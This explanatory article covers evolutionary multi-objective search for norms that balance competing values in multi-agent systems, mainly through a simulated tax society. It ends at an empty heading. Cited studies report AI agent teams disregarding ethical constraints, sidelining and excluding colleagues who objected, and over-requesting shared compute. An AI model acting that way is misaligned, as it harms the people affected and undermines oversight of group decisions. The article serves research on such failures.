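# Multi-objective evolutionary methods for aligning multi-agent systems with several competing human values

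## Agents, norms, values and trade-offs

A multi-agent system has several agents acting in a shared environment, and the outcome depends on what they all do. The agents may be trading programs, vehicles, or language models that work together by email. Multi-objective evolutionary methods are one way to govern such a group. A designer writes rules with adjustable numbers in them, expresses the human values the rules should serve as formulas, and has a computer evolve rule sets over many generations, keeping those that serve the values well. Since values such as equality and efficiency often conflict, the search produces a range of trade-offs, from which someone must choose.

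*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies several agents that draw on one energy reserve. A single withdrawal meets one agent's current demand and does no visible harm, but when many agents withdraw in the same way, the reserve runs down and all of them get worse service later. This can happen even if no agent has a bad goal, and examining the agents one at a time might reveal nothing to correct.

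### Why aligning each agent is not enough

Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, studies single models. The evidence is mixed on whether a group of well-aligned agents is itself well aligned, and the case for governing the group by rules depends on that evidence.

Changing each agent's instructions helps somewhat. In a simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents competed for a limited stock of computing power and kept requesting too much, even though they received a report on allocations and cuts each round. Prompts that ranked the system's rules above the agent's own task, or merged the two aims, made the system more efficient than prompts that ranked the task first, but they did not eliminate the problem.

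Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, made a more direct comparison by giving the same twelve jobs (ten consultancy proposals and two software projects) to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same language model. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics, which for the proposals meant adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for the single agent's. The transcripts suggest that this happened because managers divided up the job, and agents with a narrow piece, such as the financial projections, did not consider the ethical constraints. When agents did object, their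 colleagues did not answer and then left them off later emails.

The gap varies by model and project, however. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working as a team fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy jobs and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a project on treating sepsis. In the remaining project, a news recommender, the penalty of 0.142 did not shrink. Two GPT models showed no general gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. So better agents sometimes make a better group, but a designer has to test the group to find out.

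Groups can also go astray without any division of labour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put fifty copies of one model in a group, repeatedly picked one at random, told it what all the others thought, and asked which of two opinions it supported. If $m$ is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance that an agent picks the first is close to

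$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)]+1\},$$

where $\beta$ measures the pull of the majority and $h$ the model's own leaning. A strong pull and a weak leaning can trap the group in the opinion that its members disfavour. This happened to the model Gemma 3 27B on a question about gender and biological sex: from an even start the group always settled on one side, but when 45 of the 50 agents began on the other side, virtually every run ended there. On renewable energy against fossil fuels the same model always came back to renewables. "Misaligned" has a thin meaning in this experiment, since it covers any departure from where the group would have gone from an even start, whether or not anyone would regret the result. The dependence on starting conditions is real all the same, and no test of a single agent would reveal it.

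Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that aligned agents can form a troublesome collective, and that an aligned collective can still do harm once it encounters people, institutions and changing incentives. Good rules for the group may therefore not be enough to prevent harm.

### Norms and values

If the trouble arises from how the agents interact, a designer can try to change the rules of their interaction. The operator of the energy reserve might cap each withdrawal, or charge a price that rises as the reserve falls. Such rules are called norms. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, recommend norms because whoever runs a platform often did not build the agents that use it and cannot inspect or retrain them. A norm may make the forbidden act impossible, as software often can, or it may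 leave the agents free to disobey and rely on detecting and punishing violations.

The norms considered here have numerical parameters. Montes and Sierra's example is a toy society of 200 agents with random starting wealth, ten of whom always try to evade tax. Its four norms have twelve parameters in total. The first norm sets a tax rate for each of five wealth groups, the second sets the share of the common fund each group gets back, the third sets the chance of catching an evader, and the fourth sets the fine. A norm set, called a "normative system" in the literature, is the collection of norms with every parameter given a value, so raising the fine from 61% to 62% produces a different norm set. The algorithm searches the space of permitted combinations.

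"Norm" can also mean a convention, a pattern of behaviour that spreads through a group without anybody laying it down. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* summarises an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which randomly paired language-model agents each chose a word from a short list and earned a reward if their words matched. The whole population came to agree on one word, sometimes one that its members were individually unlikely to choose. Critics objected that such results cannot be distinguished from data leakage, in which models repeat what their training text contains. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the finding and points out that groups favoured particular words even when the individual agents began without a preference.

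The evolutionary methods need norms that somebody imposes, because adjusting a number is useful only if somebody has the power to set it. Conventions still exist alongside these norms. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes a hypothetical prediction market where agents are meant to pool their information by betting but instead herd towards early signals. The operator could respond by delaying the release of everyone's combined positions. This delay would be an imposed norm meant to change a convention, and the operator would have to watch the market afterwards to find out whether it had worked.

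A value is something that people hold desirable and use as a standard for judging outcomes. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) distinguish values from norms using the example of parental leave. Granting maternity leave is a norm, while equality between men and women is a value that may lead a company to give both parents the same leave. Values are also more general than norms. Montes and Sierra, who take their account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, note that equality can mean redistributing wealth in a debate on taxes and splitting the chores in a household. Someone must therefore specify what a value means in a given context before a computer can use it.

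Values normally conflict. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, mention traffic-control agents that put efficiency ahead of fairness and so deepen social inequality. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process that includes balancing the demands that different groups' values create.

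### Comparing norm sets on several values

An objective is one quantity to maximise. In these methods it is normally an alignment score, which measures how well the society satisfies one value under a given norm set. Scores come from simulation and run from -1 to +1. Montes and Sierra scored their toy society on equality of wealth and on "fairness", by which they meant only that tax evaders should end up in the poorest fifth. Three of their norm sets scored as follows.

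| Norm set | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Best found for equality | 0.95 | -0.28 |
| Best found for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| No taxes and no fines | 0.34 | -0.59 |

One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In symbols, $a$ dominates $b$ when $f_i(a) \geq f_i(b)$ for every objective $i$ and $f_j(a) > f_j(b)$ for some $j$. Both tax regimes in the table dominate the society without taxes, so anyone who cares only about these two scores should reject that society, however much or little weight they put on equality.

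Neither tax regime dominates the other. Moving from the equality regime to the fairness regime lowers equality by 0.35 points and raises fairness by 1.21 points. Comparing these changes directly assumes that a point of equality is worth about as much as a point of fairness, and the simulation gives no basis for that assumption. The outcomes behind the numbers are easier to debate. Under the equality regime, wealth is very even, and most of the evaders finish as the richest people in the society. The fairness regime moves the evaders to the bottom of the wealth distribution but also makes many law-abiding agents poorer.

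The Pareto front is the set of scores of all candidates that no feasible candidate dominates. Of the three norm sets in the table, only the two tax regimes are undominated. They may not lie on the true front, because a norm set that nobody has tried could dominate them. For example, one scoring 0.65 on equality and 0.95 on fairness would dominate the fairness regime. Montes and Sierra allowed their search to stop once a candidate had passed 0.9, so 0.95 and 0.93 are high scores but not proven maxima. This kind of algorithm approximates the front, and researchers have to check separately how good the approximation is.

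### Breeding norm sets

There are too many possible norm sets to try them all. A grid with ten settings for each of the twelve numbers in the toy society has a trillion cells, and far too many remain even after excluding those where the five payback shares don't add up to one. There is also no formula for the alignment score whose gradient could guide the search, because each score is an average over simulated histories.

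An evolutionary algorithm does not need such a formula. It starts with a population of candidates, usually random, and gives each a fitness, a number or ranking that measures how good it is. Selection picks parents, with fitter candidates more likely to be chosen. Crossover combines two parents into offspring, for instance by blending their tax rates, and mutation makes small random changes to the offspring. The offspring replace most or all of the old population, and the cycle repeats until the scores are good enough or stop improving.

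Published versions vary these steps. Montes and Sierra kept 100 norm sets in each generation. They chose each parent by drawing two sets at random and taking the fitter one. They also carried the best five sets over unchanged to the next generation, so the top score could never fall. They describe no separate mutation step, but a setting in their blending rule controls how widely the search explores.

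Their fitness was a single number, so each value needed a separate search. A multi-objective evolutionary algorithm scores each value separately and typically uses Pareto dominance to decide which candidates survive, so one run can return a range of trade-offs. Riad and colleagues applied such algorithms to an adapted version of the same tax society.

The vocabulary of evolution makes it easy to confuse the two populations in Montes and Sierra's experiment. The candidate population is the 100 norm sets, which compete, breed and disappear, and those with poor scores are unlikely to leave descendants. The agent population is the 200 taxpayers and evaders, who do not compete or breed, and who stay in the society even if they lose all their money. The simulation runs the agents through ten rounds of taxation under each norm set and repeats this 500 times to get a reliable average, which comes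 to some 50,000 simulated histories for each generation of norm sets.

In other research, the agents themselves evolve. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system named Evolutionary Agent, in which the experimenters set initial social norms and a desired direction of change, and agents that conform better are more likely to reproduce. Their strategies spread and become new norms. A report that "the population became fairer" would mean here that the agents had changed, whereas in the tax experiment it would mean that the algorithm had found better rules for the same agents.

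The term "evolution strategies" usually refers to a specific family of evolutionary methods, not to all of them. These methods adjust lists of continuous numbers, chiefly by random mutation. The family goes back to the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg in the 1960s, and its best-known modern member, CMA-ES, uses successful candidates to learn which directions to mutate in. Most of the work on norms and values instead uses genetic algorithms, the branch in which crossover between parents is central.

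### From values to enacted rules

Riad and colleagues describe the whole course of the process, with a regulating agent in the role of government. In order, it runs like this:

1. The regulator collects the values of the different groups, adds its own, and has a formula that scores each one.
2. An evolutionary algorithm searches the permitted settings of the norms, treating every value as a separate objective.
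3. The search returns an approximate Pareto front, with the norm set that produced each point on it.
4. Somebody chooses one point. In Riad and colleagues' model the agents vote.
5. The regulator enacts the chosen norm set, and the agents live under it.

Well before the fourth step, people decide whose values count, which formula represents each value, which norms exist and how far their parameters may vary. Montes and Sierra, for example, cap the chance of catching an evader at one half to imitate the difficulty of enforcing tax law, and every trade-off their search can find depends on that cap. A computer can then discard the dominated norm sets without information about how anyone ranks equality against fairness. Großmann accepts that a system can manage competing objectives jointly without resolving the conflict between them, but argues that this still requires continuing normative choices.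 The question for evolutionary methods is therefore how much of a disagreement about values the search can settle, and how much people must still decide when they set up the scores or choose from the front.

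## Turning a value into a number

An evolutionary algorithm compares norm sets only by the numbers it receives, so someone must first decide how to score an outcome's equality or fairness. Montes and Sierra start by turning the value into a goal for the setting. For equality in a tax system, the goal might be a narrow spread of wealth. The designer then writes this goal as a formula, the semantics function $f_v$, which grades any state of the society from -1 (strongly opposes the value $v$) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strongly promotes it). A state is a full description of the society at one moment. The alignment score of a norm set depends on the states that the society reaches under it.

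Montes and Sierra define values in terms of goals because anyone can check how far a society has met a goal, and because this gives the designer complete control over what a value means. The agents who live under the norms have no say in the formula used to measure the value.

### The alignment score

For a norm set $N$ and a value $v$, the alignment score is

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}=\mathbb{E}\left[f_v(\mathrm{out}(P_N))\right].$$

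Here $P_N$ is a path, a random sequence of states through which the society may pass under $N$, and $\mathrm{out}$ picks out the last state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, the average over all possible paths weighted by how likely they are. Montes and Sierra estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling, taking the mean over their 500 simulated runs of ten steps each:

$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}\approx\frac{1}{500}\sum_{k=1}^{500} f_v\big(s_{10}^{(k)}\big),$$

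where $s_{10}^{(k)}$ is the state at the end of run $k$. Since every grade lies between -1 and +1, the standard error of this estimate cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045, and it will often be much smaller. Even so, two norm sets whose scores differ by a hundredth may really be tied.

### The tax society

The 200 agents of the toy society start with wealth drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. At each step the simulation ranks them by wealth and splits them into five groups of 40, with the poorest in group 1. The 190 law-abiding agents pay a fraction of their current wealth into a common fund, at the rate set for their group. The ten evaders try to pay nothing. If the authorities catch an evader, it pays the tax plus a further fraction as a fine, up to everything it has. The simulation then adds 5% to the fund and divides it into five portions, one for each group, which the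 group's members share equally. Evaders receive a share even if they escaped detection and paid nothing.

The twelve parameters may vary within these limits:

| Norm | Parameters | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Five rates, one per wealth group | 0 to 1 each |
| Redistribution | Five shares of the fund, one per group | 0 to 1 each, summing to 1 |
| Detection | Chance of catching an evader at each step | 0 to 1/2 |
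| Fine | Extra fraction charged to a caught evader | 0 to 1 |

The shares must sum to 1, so the whole fund goes back to the agents, and one group's share can rise only if another's falls. The agents don't decide whether to pay, a simplification that Montes and Sierra adopted for this example only.

They measure equality with the Gini index $G$, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything:

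$$f_{\text{eq}}(s)=1-2G(s),\qquad G(s)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The $x_i$ are the agents' wealths, $\bar{x}$ is their average and $n$ is the number of agents. For example, four agents might have wealths of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The gaps between the six pairs are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 100. The sum in the formula includes each pair twice, once in each order, so the numerator is 200. The denominator is $2\times 16\times 25=800$, so the Gini index is 0.25 and the equality score is 0.5. If the richest agent gives 10 to the poorest, the wealths become 20, 20, 30 and 30, the Gini index falls to 0.1 and the score rises to 0.8.

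Fairness depends on where the evaders finish:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(s)=2\,\hat{P}(\text{poorest group}\mid\text{evader})-1,$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the proportion of evaders in group 1. If seven of the ten are there, the score is $2\times 0.7-1=0.4$. The top score of +1 requires all ten to be there, which is possible because the group has 40 places. Read backwards, the formula turns the scores in the previous section into outcomes. The best norm set for fairness, at 0.93, puts between nine and ten evaders in the poorest group on average, and the best one for equality, at -0.28, puts between three and four there.

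### What the formulas leave out

In an earlier version of this work, *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) call such formulas proxies for the values they represent. The fairness proxy is narrow because it leaves out law-abiding agents, which is why the best norm set for fairness could score so well while making many of them poorer. That norm set took heavily from the richer groups, where uncaught evaders gather, and directed the money to the middle. Honest agents in the richer groups paid the same high rates. Most people would want a fair tax system to spare those who obey it, but this formula does not reward norms for doing so.

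The formula also distinguishes only between evaders in group 1, the poorest, and evaders in any other group. Montes and Sierra say that having rich evaders under the best norms for equality offends their own sense of a fair tax code, but the fairness score would have been the same if those evaders had finished in the second-poorest group.

The equality score also doesn't reflect how much wealth there is or who holds it. Halving everyone's wealth in the four-agent example, to 5, 10, 15 and 20, leaves the score at 0.5, because the Gini index measures only relative differences. The score also stays the same if an evader and an honest agent swap wealth. A designer who cares about poverty or about who holds the wealth has to write another formula and add it as a separate objective.

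The alignment score depends only on the final state, so it misses harm that happens along the way, even with better formulas. Suppose a society scores -0.5 on equality for nine steps and 0.9 on the tenth. Its final-state score is 0.9, although its average over the ten steps is -0.36 and its lowest score is -0.5. Montes and Sierra mention the average and the minimum as alternatives. Choosing between them is a moral decision as well as a technical one, because an average lets good periods make up for bad ones and a minimum does not. The length of the path also matters, since norms that look good after ten steps might look bad after fifty.

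Another proposal is to score changes from one state to the next. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023), which builds on a framework by Sierra and colleagues, defines alignment as the average change in preference over every transition on every path. In its driving example, a car that always drives slowly stays in a safe state, so its safety alignment is 0. A car that drives fast when it is safe to do so can pass from safe to unsafe (a change of -0.2) and then to an accident (-0.4). Its alignment over all paths is about -0.22, so the measure ranks the slow car higher, as one would hope.

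But averaging changes does not necessarily record harm along the way. If the preference for one state over another is simply the difference between their scores, everything between the start and the finish cancels out:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[f_v(s_{i+1})-f_v(s_i)\big]=\frac{f_v(s_n)-f_v(s_0)}{n}.$$

A society that collapses and recovers gets the same score as one where nothing happened, and so does a society that starts in misery and stays there. The definition allows other preference functions, such as one that counts losses more heavily than gains, which would prevent a recovery from cancelling out a collapse. Barez and Torr state that nobody has yet validated their formalism empirically.

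### Equal scores and equal importance

Montes and Sierra put all semantics functions on one scale from -1 to +1 to make values easier to compare. Their society without taxes shows that a shared scale does little to guarantee comparable scores. Its norms leave everyone's starting wealth untouched, and wealth drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 has a Gini index of about one third, which gives an equality score of about 0.33. A randomly placed evader has a one-in-five chance of being in the poorest fifth, which gives a fairness score of -0.6. The simulated scores were 0.34 and -0.59. These scores mostly reflect where each formula has its zero, which is at a Gini index of one half for equality and at half of the evaders in the poorest group for fairness. They therefore don't show that a random distribution of wealth moderately promotes equality and seriously violates fairness.

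A designer could just as reasonably have set zero fairness at the one-in-five rate expected by chance, using the formula $(\hat{P}-0.2)/0.8$. A society with all ten evaders in the poorest group would still score +1. The fairness gap between the best norm set for fairness and the best one for equality would shrink from 1.21 to about 0.76, although neither society had changed. The equality gap would still be 0.35. Shifting or stretching a scale does not affect which norm sets dominate which, because Pareto dominance compares scores on each value separately. The choice of scale does matter for any method that adds the two scores or uses the lower of the two.

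### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Montes and Sierra's account is consequentialist: a norm serves a value only if it leads to states that score well on it. The main alternative judges the actions that norms require, permit or forbid. In Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, a decision maker states how praiseworthy it is under each value to perform an action, $\alpha^+$, and how praiseworthy it is to skip it, $\alpha^-$. Both numbers run from -1 to +1 and may not have the same sign. An obligation to perform the action then promotes the value to the degree

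$$\frac{\alpha^+-\alpha^-}{2}.$$

A prohibition gets the obligation's score with its sign reversed, and a permission gets whatever fraction of that score the decision maker sets.

In their worked example, agents walk between two points and find rubbish in the way. Cleaning it up scores 0.8 for civility and not doing so scores 0, so an obligation to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness the scores are -0.5 and 0.5, so the obligation demotes timeliness by 0.5. The decision maker prefers civility, and a conversion rule gives it a weight of 2 against 1 for timeliness, for a total of $2\times 0.4-0.5=0.3$. An obligation to clean up all the rubbish in sight totals 0, and permission to kick it aside totals -1, so the method selects the obligation to clear only what is in the way. The obligation to clean up everything would have the highest total if civility had more than five times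 the weight of timeliness, and ranking the two values doesn't determine how much more weight civility should get.

Judging actions needs no simulation and, unlike an outcome score, can express the idea that an act is wrong whatever its consequences. But it does not show how norms work together. Serramia and colleagues add up the contributions of the separate norms, so a fine for evasion would count towards fairness even if there were no chance of catching an evader. A simulation would show that the fine had no effect.

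The two accounts also suit different kinds of search. Serramia and colleagues pick a compatible subset from a finite list of norms, which standard optimisation software can do. A judgement that taxing the rich is praiseworthy does not distinguish a tax rate of 30% from one of 31%. A simulated outcome can shift with every such change, so an evolutionary algorithm can use it to compare similar rates.

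Montes and Sierra criticised earlier work in this tradition for stating how far each norm supports a value without justifying it. Deriving support from judgements about actions partly answers this criticism, but somebody must still supply the judgements. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, had avoided numerical degrees of support because they are hard to establish and invite error and bias. In their method, the decision maker says only which values each norm promotes. At an airport border, for instance, letting everyone cross freely promotes free movement, while passport and security checks promote safety. The method then ranks sets of norms using the ranking of the values. The decision maker doesn't have to claim more precision than they have, but the method doesn't measure how much a norm promotes a value.

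The 2023 paper uses judgements from the European Values Study, a large survey, to recommend laws on divorce and on adoption by homosexual couples in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. It uses two values, religion and permissiveness. The judgements for religion come from respondents who consider religion important, and those for permissiveness come from everyone else. Each value's weight is the share of respondents in its group. For adoption in Sweden, this gives $0.31\times 0.44+0.69\times 0.61=0.56$. The method recommends permitting both practices in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

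Serramia and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but it is a weak measure of values. In Albania, "permissiveness" scores -0.58 on adoption, so it counts against permitting adoption. The score is negative because it measures what less religious Albanians think about homosexual couples as parents, not what permissiveness implies. The method also weights each group's average by the group's size, so the total is in effect the average opinion of everyone surveyed. The values therefore don't affect the total, and the method doesn't protect a minority that the majority disapproves of.

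### Learning the numbers from people's choices

Some recent research tries to learn both the formulas and the weights from people's preferences instead of leaving them to a designer. In Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, people compare pairs of options in two ways: which of the two better serves a given value, and which they prefer overall. The first kind of comparison trains a function $A_v$ for each value, shared by the whole society, which does the job of a semantics function. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people judge option $e$ to serve the value better than option $e'$ is

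$$p(e,e')=\frac{\exp A_v(e)}{\exp A_v(e)+\exp A_v(e')}.$$

The method uses the second kind of comparison to learn value systems, which here are sets of weights on the values. It sorts people into groups and learns one value system for each group. To avoid getting stuck on a poor grouping, it borrows from evolutionary algorithms, keeping a collection of candidate solutions, mutating some of them and discarding dominated ones. The candidates that evolve are models of what people value, not norms.

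The test used data on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. One value system for everybody reproduced 80.7% of the average traveller's choices, and three value systems reproduced 84.5%. Averaged over ten runs, the three groups were:

| Main value of the group | Weight on it | Travellers | Choices reproduced |
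|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time | 0.70 | 88 | 79.7% |
| Money | 0.89 | 38 | 81.6% |

The improvement is modest, and adding groups generally improves the fit. Trip purpose, which the method did not use during training, is better evidence that the groups are real. Business travellers made up 23% of the time-saving group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16% of the money-saving group but 8% of the whole sample.

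This approach could in principle solve the problem of bad proxies, since people themselves would say which outcomes are fairer or more equal. The train study did not test that. Its learned functions agreed perfectly with the comparisons for each value, but the researchers had generated those comparisons from the features of the routes, without asking travellers what comfort meant to them. A shorter journey saved time, a cheaper one saved money, and one with both fewer changes and more frequent trains was more comfortable. The researchers left comfort undefined in the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. The single value system put 99% of its weight on comfort, and the researchers suggest this was possibly because the model could rank those routes either way on comfort. If so, a gap in the definition of one value can distort the apparent importance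 of all of them.

A follow-up deals with harm along the way. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask people to compare whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, and learn a reward for each step:

$$G_V(\tau)=\sum_i \mathbf{R}_V(s_i,a_i).$$

The vector $\mathbf{R}_V$ has one entry for each value, and the score of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards over its steps. A bad period now lowers the score even if the society recovers, although later gains can still cancel earlier harm. Because the reward depends on the action $a_i$ as well as the state $s_i$, the function can also penalise an objectionable act that leads to a good result, which brings the outcome-based and action-based accounts closer together. The evaluation uses synthetic decision problems,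 so it does not show how well the method would capture a real society's values.

Learned weights also give some information about how values trade off, which a common scale from -1 to +1 does not. But they describe people's choices, which may not reflect their values. A traveller who always takes the cheapest train may be short of money. Both studies also assume that people in a society largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. This is plausible for saving time on a train journey but much less so for fairness in taxation, where one person may want evaders punished and another may care more about sparing honest taxpayers. A single shared function would have to override one of them.

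## Searching with a single combined score

The simplest way to serve several values is scalarisation, which combines their alignment scores into one number and searches for the norm set that maximises it. Montes and Sierra first searched for the best norms for equality and for fairness separately, then tried two ways of combining the scores in their tax society.

### The genetic algorithm

All four searches use the same genetic algorithm, with 100 norm sets in each generation. The algorithm chooses parents through one-against-one tournaments, so a mediocre norm set can still become a parent if it is paired with a worse one. This keeps some variety in the population.

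The parents breed by intermediate recombination, a form of crossover for continuous numbers. In the standard version, if the parents have the values $a$ and $b$ for some parameter, the child gets

$$c=a+\alpha(b-a),$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between $-p$ and $1+p$. Montes and Sierra set $p$ to 0.25, so parents with tax rates of 20% and 40% can have a child with any rate from 15% to 45%. If $p$ were 0, every child would lie between its parents and the population could only contract. The overshoot lets the search explore, which is the reason Montes and Sierra gave in their 2021 paper for leaving out mutation. A further adjustment keeps the five shares of the common fund adding up to 1.

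The five best old candidates then replace the five worst offspring. If no candidate passes 0.9, the search stops after 50 generations without a new best candidate, or after 500 generations in total. A search that runs all 500 generations simulates about 25 million histories of the society.

Many optimisation methods would instead follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters raise the score fastest. That is difficult here because the score has no formula and because, within a single simulated history, a small change in a parameter tends to have either no effect or a sudden one. A slightly higher tax rate may leave every evader in the same wealth group, while a further small rise pushes one of them into the poorest group and makes the fairness score jump by 0.2. A researcher could estimate the slope by nudging each parameter and rerunning the simulations, but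 sampling error might hide the effect of a small nudge. A tournament doesn't require the slope because it only compares the scores of two candidates. Other gradient-free methods, such as simulated annealing, would also suit the problem, and Montes and Sierra do not insist on a genetic algorithm.

The four searches produced these regimes, with tax rates and shares listed from the poorest group to the richest:

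| Score maximised | Equality | Fairness | Tax rates (%) | Shares of fund (%) | Detection | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% |
| Lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% |

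### Multiplying the scores

The product search grades each final state by

$$F(s)=\begin{cases}-f_{\text{eq}}(s)\,f_{\text{fair}}(s) & \text{if both scores are negative}\\ f_{\text{eq}}(s)\,f_{\text{fair}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Multiplying the scores favors balance between the values. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.09, while 0.5 and 0.5, which have the same sum, have a product of 0.25. But two negative numbers have a positive product, so without the first line of the formula, a society at -0.5 on both values would score the same as one at +0.5 on both.

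This repair fails when one score is negative and the other positive, because raising the positive score then lowers the product. The society without taxes has a combined score of -0.22. The equality regime scores higher on both values but has a combined score of -0.26, so the formula ranks it below a norm set that it dominates. The flaw did no visible harm here, because the search ended where both scores are positive and the product rises with each of them. A designer whose norms cannot lift both values above zero would need a different formula.

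Montes and Sierra report a combined score of 0.66 for the product regime, although 0.71 × 0.88 is only about 0.62. The average of a product need not equal the product of the averages, but part of the difference may be luck, because a search that keeps the best of thousands of sampled scores tends to keep overestimates.

### Raising the lower score

The fourth search rests on what Montes and Sierra call compatibility. Values are compatible to degree $d$ under a norm set if each of them has an alignment score of at least $d$. The highest such $d$, the compatibility degree, is therefore the norm set's lowest score: -0.28 for the equality regime, 0.60 for the fairness regime and 0.71 for the product regime. A maximin search looks for the norm set that makes this lowest score as high as possible:

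$$N^{\ddagger}=\arg\max_{N}\ \min_{v}\ \mathrm{Algn}_{N,v}.$$

It reached 0.74 on both values. Equal scores are a natural result when values conflict, because as long as one score is higher, the search can usually lower it to raise the other. The formula doesn't require the scores to be equal.

The sacrifice can be large. Compared with the product regime, the maximin regime gains 0.03 in equality and loses 0.14 in fairness. The rule counts this as progress because fairness does not become the lower score until it falls to 0.74. Montes and Sierra concede that one could see little improvement over the product regime. Maximin also ignores gains in any value that is not the lowest. A norm set scoring 0.74 on equality and 0.80 on fairness would dominate the one they found, but it would have the same compatibility degree, so the search would not rank it higher.

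The compatibility degree also depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging. Suppose half of the simulated histories end with an equality score of 1 and a fairness score of 0, and the other half end with the scores reversed. Both averages are 0.5, so the compatibility degree is 0.5, even though one value scored 0 in every history. Taking the lower score within each history and then averaging would give 0. A designer who wants the same society to satisfy both values should use this second calculation. Montes and Sierra use the first and distinguish it from the second.

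### What the taxes do

The equality regime taxes every group at between 20% and 35% and returns fairly similar shares to all, which pulls everyone's wealth towards the average. If all agents paid 27% and received equal shares, the gap between any two of them would shrink by 27% each round, and about 4% of the original gap would remain after ten rounds. Much steeper taxes on the rich might make rich and poor swap places, which would not lower the Gini index.

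In the fairness regime, an evader who falls into the poorest group has almost no way of leaving it, because its members pay 1% in tax and share only 2% of the fund. The detection chance and the fine are close to those of the equality regime, so the large difference in fairness score must come mainly from the tax rates and the shares of the fund.

The product regime keeps the trap and taxes everyone outside it at 56% or more. It also has a higher fine, which only evaders pay, and Montes and Sierra suggest that this punishes them with less damage to equality. But the maximin regime scores lower on fairness than the product regime, even though it has the highest fine of all and a greater chance of detecting evaders. Catching and fining evaders is evidently not enough to keep them poor. In the sample run that Montes and Sierra plot for the maximin regime, the society splits into two tight clusters,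 one above a wealth of 50 and one below it, with the evaders in the lower one. Few people would call that society equal, but its Gini index is low enough for an equality score of 0.74.

Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value to measure how much each norm contributes to alignment. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a team's result among its members. Here, it is the change in the alignment score when a norm is introduced, averaged over all 24 orders in which the four norms could be introduced one at a time. Until a norm is introduced, it has a neutral setting: no taxes, equal shares, no detection or no fine. Each column below shows the norms' shares of the score for which the search optimised that regime.

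| Norm | Equality regime | Fairness regime | Product regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column should add up to the regime's improvement over the society without taxes. The equality column does (0.95 - 0.34 = 0.61), and taxes account for most of the total. The fairness column adds up to 1.52 and divides the credit among norms that depend on each other, since a fine has no effect without detection. The product column adds up to 0.83, but a combined score of 0.66 would imply 0.88, which also suggests that 0.66 is too high.

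The zero for taxes in the product regime may be an average in which gains and losses cancel, since Montes and Sierra found that introducing a norm into this regime sometimes lowers the combined score. Taxes probably do harm when there is no detection, because evaders keep their money while everyone else pays, and do good once detection is in place. The zero therefore does not mean that the government could abolish taxes.

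### Choosing with weights

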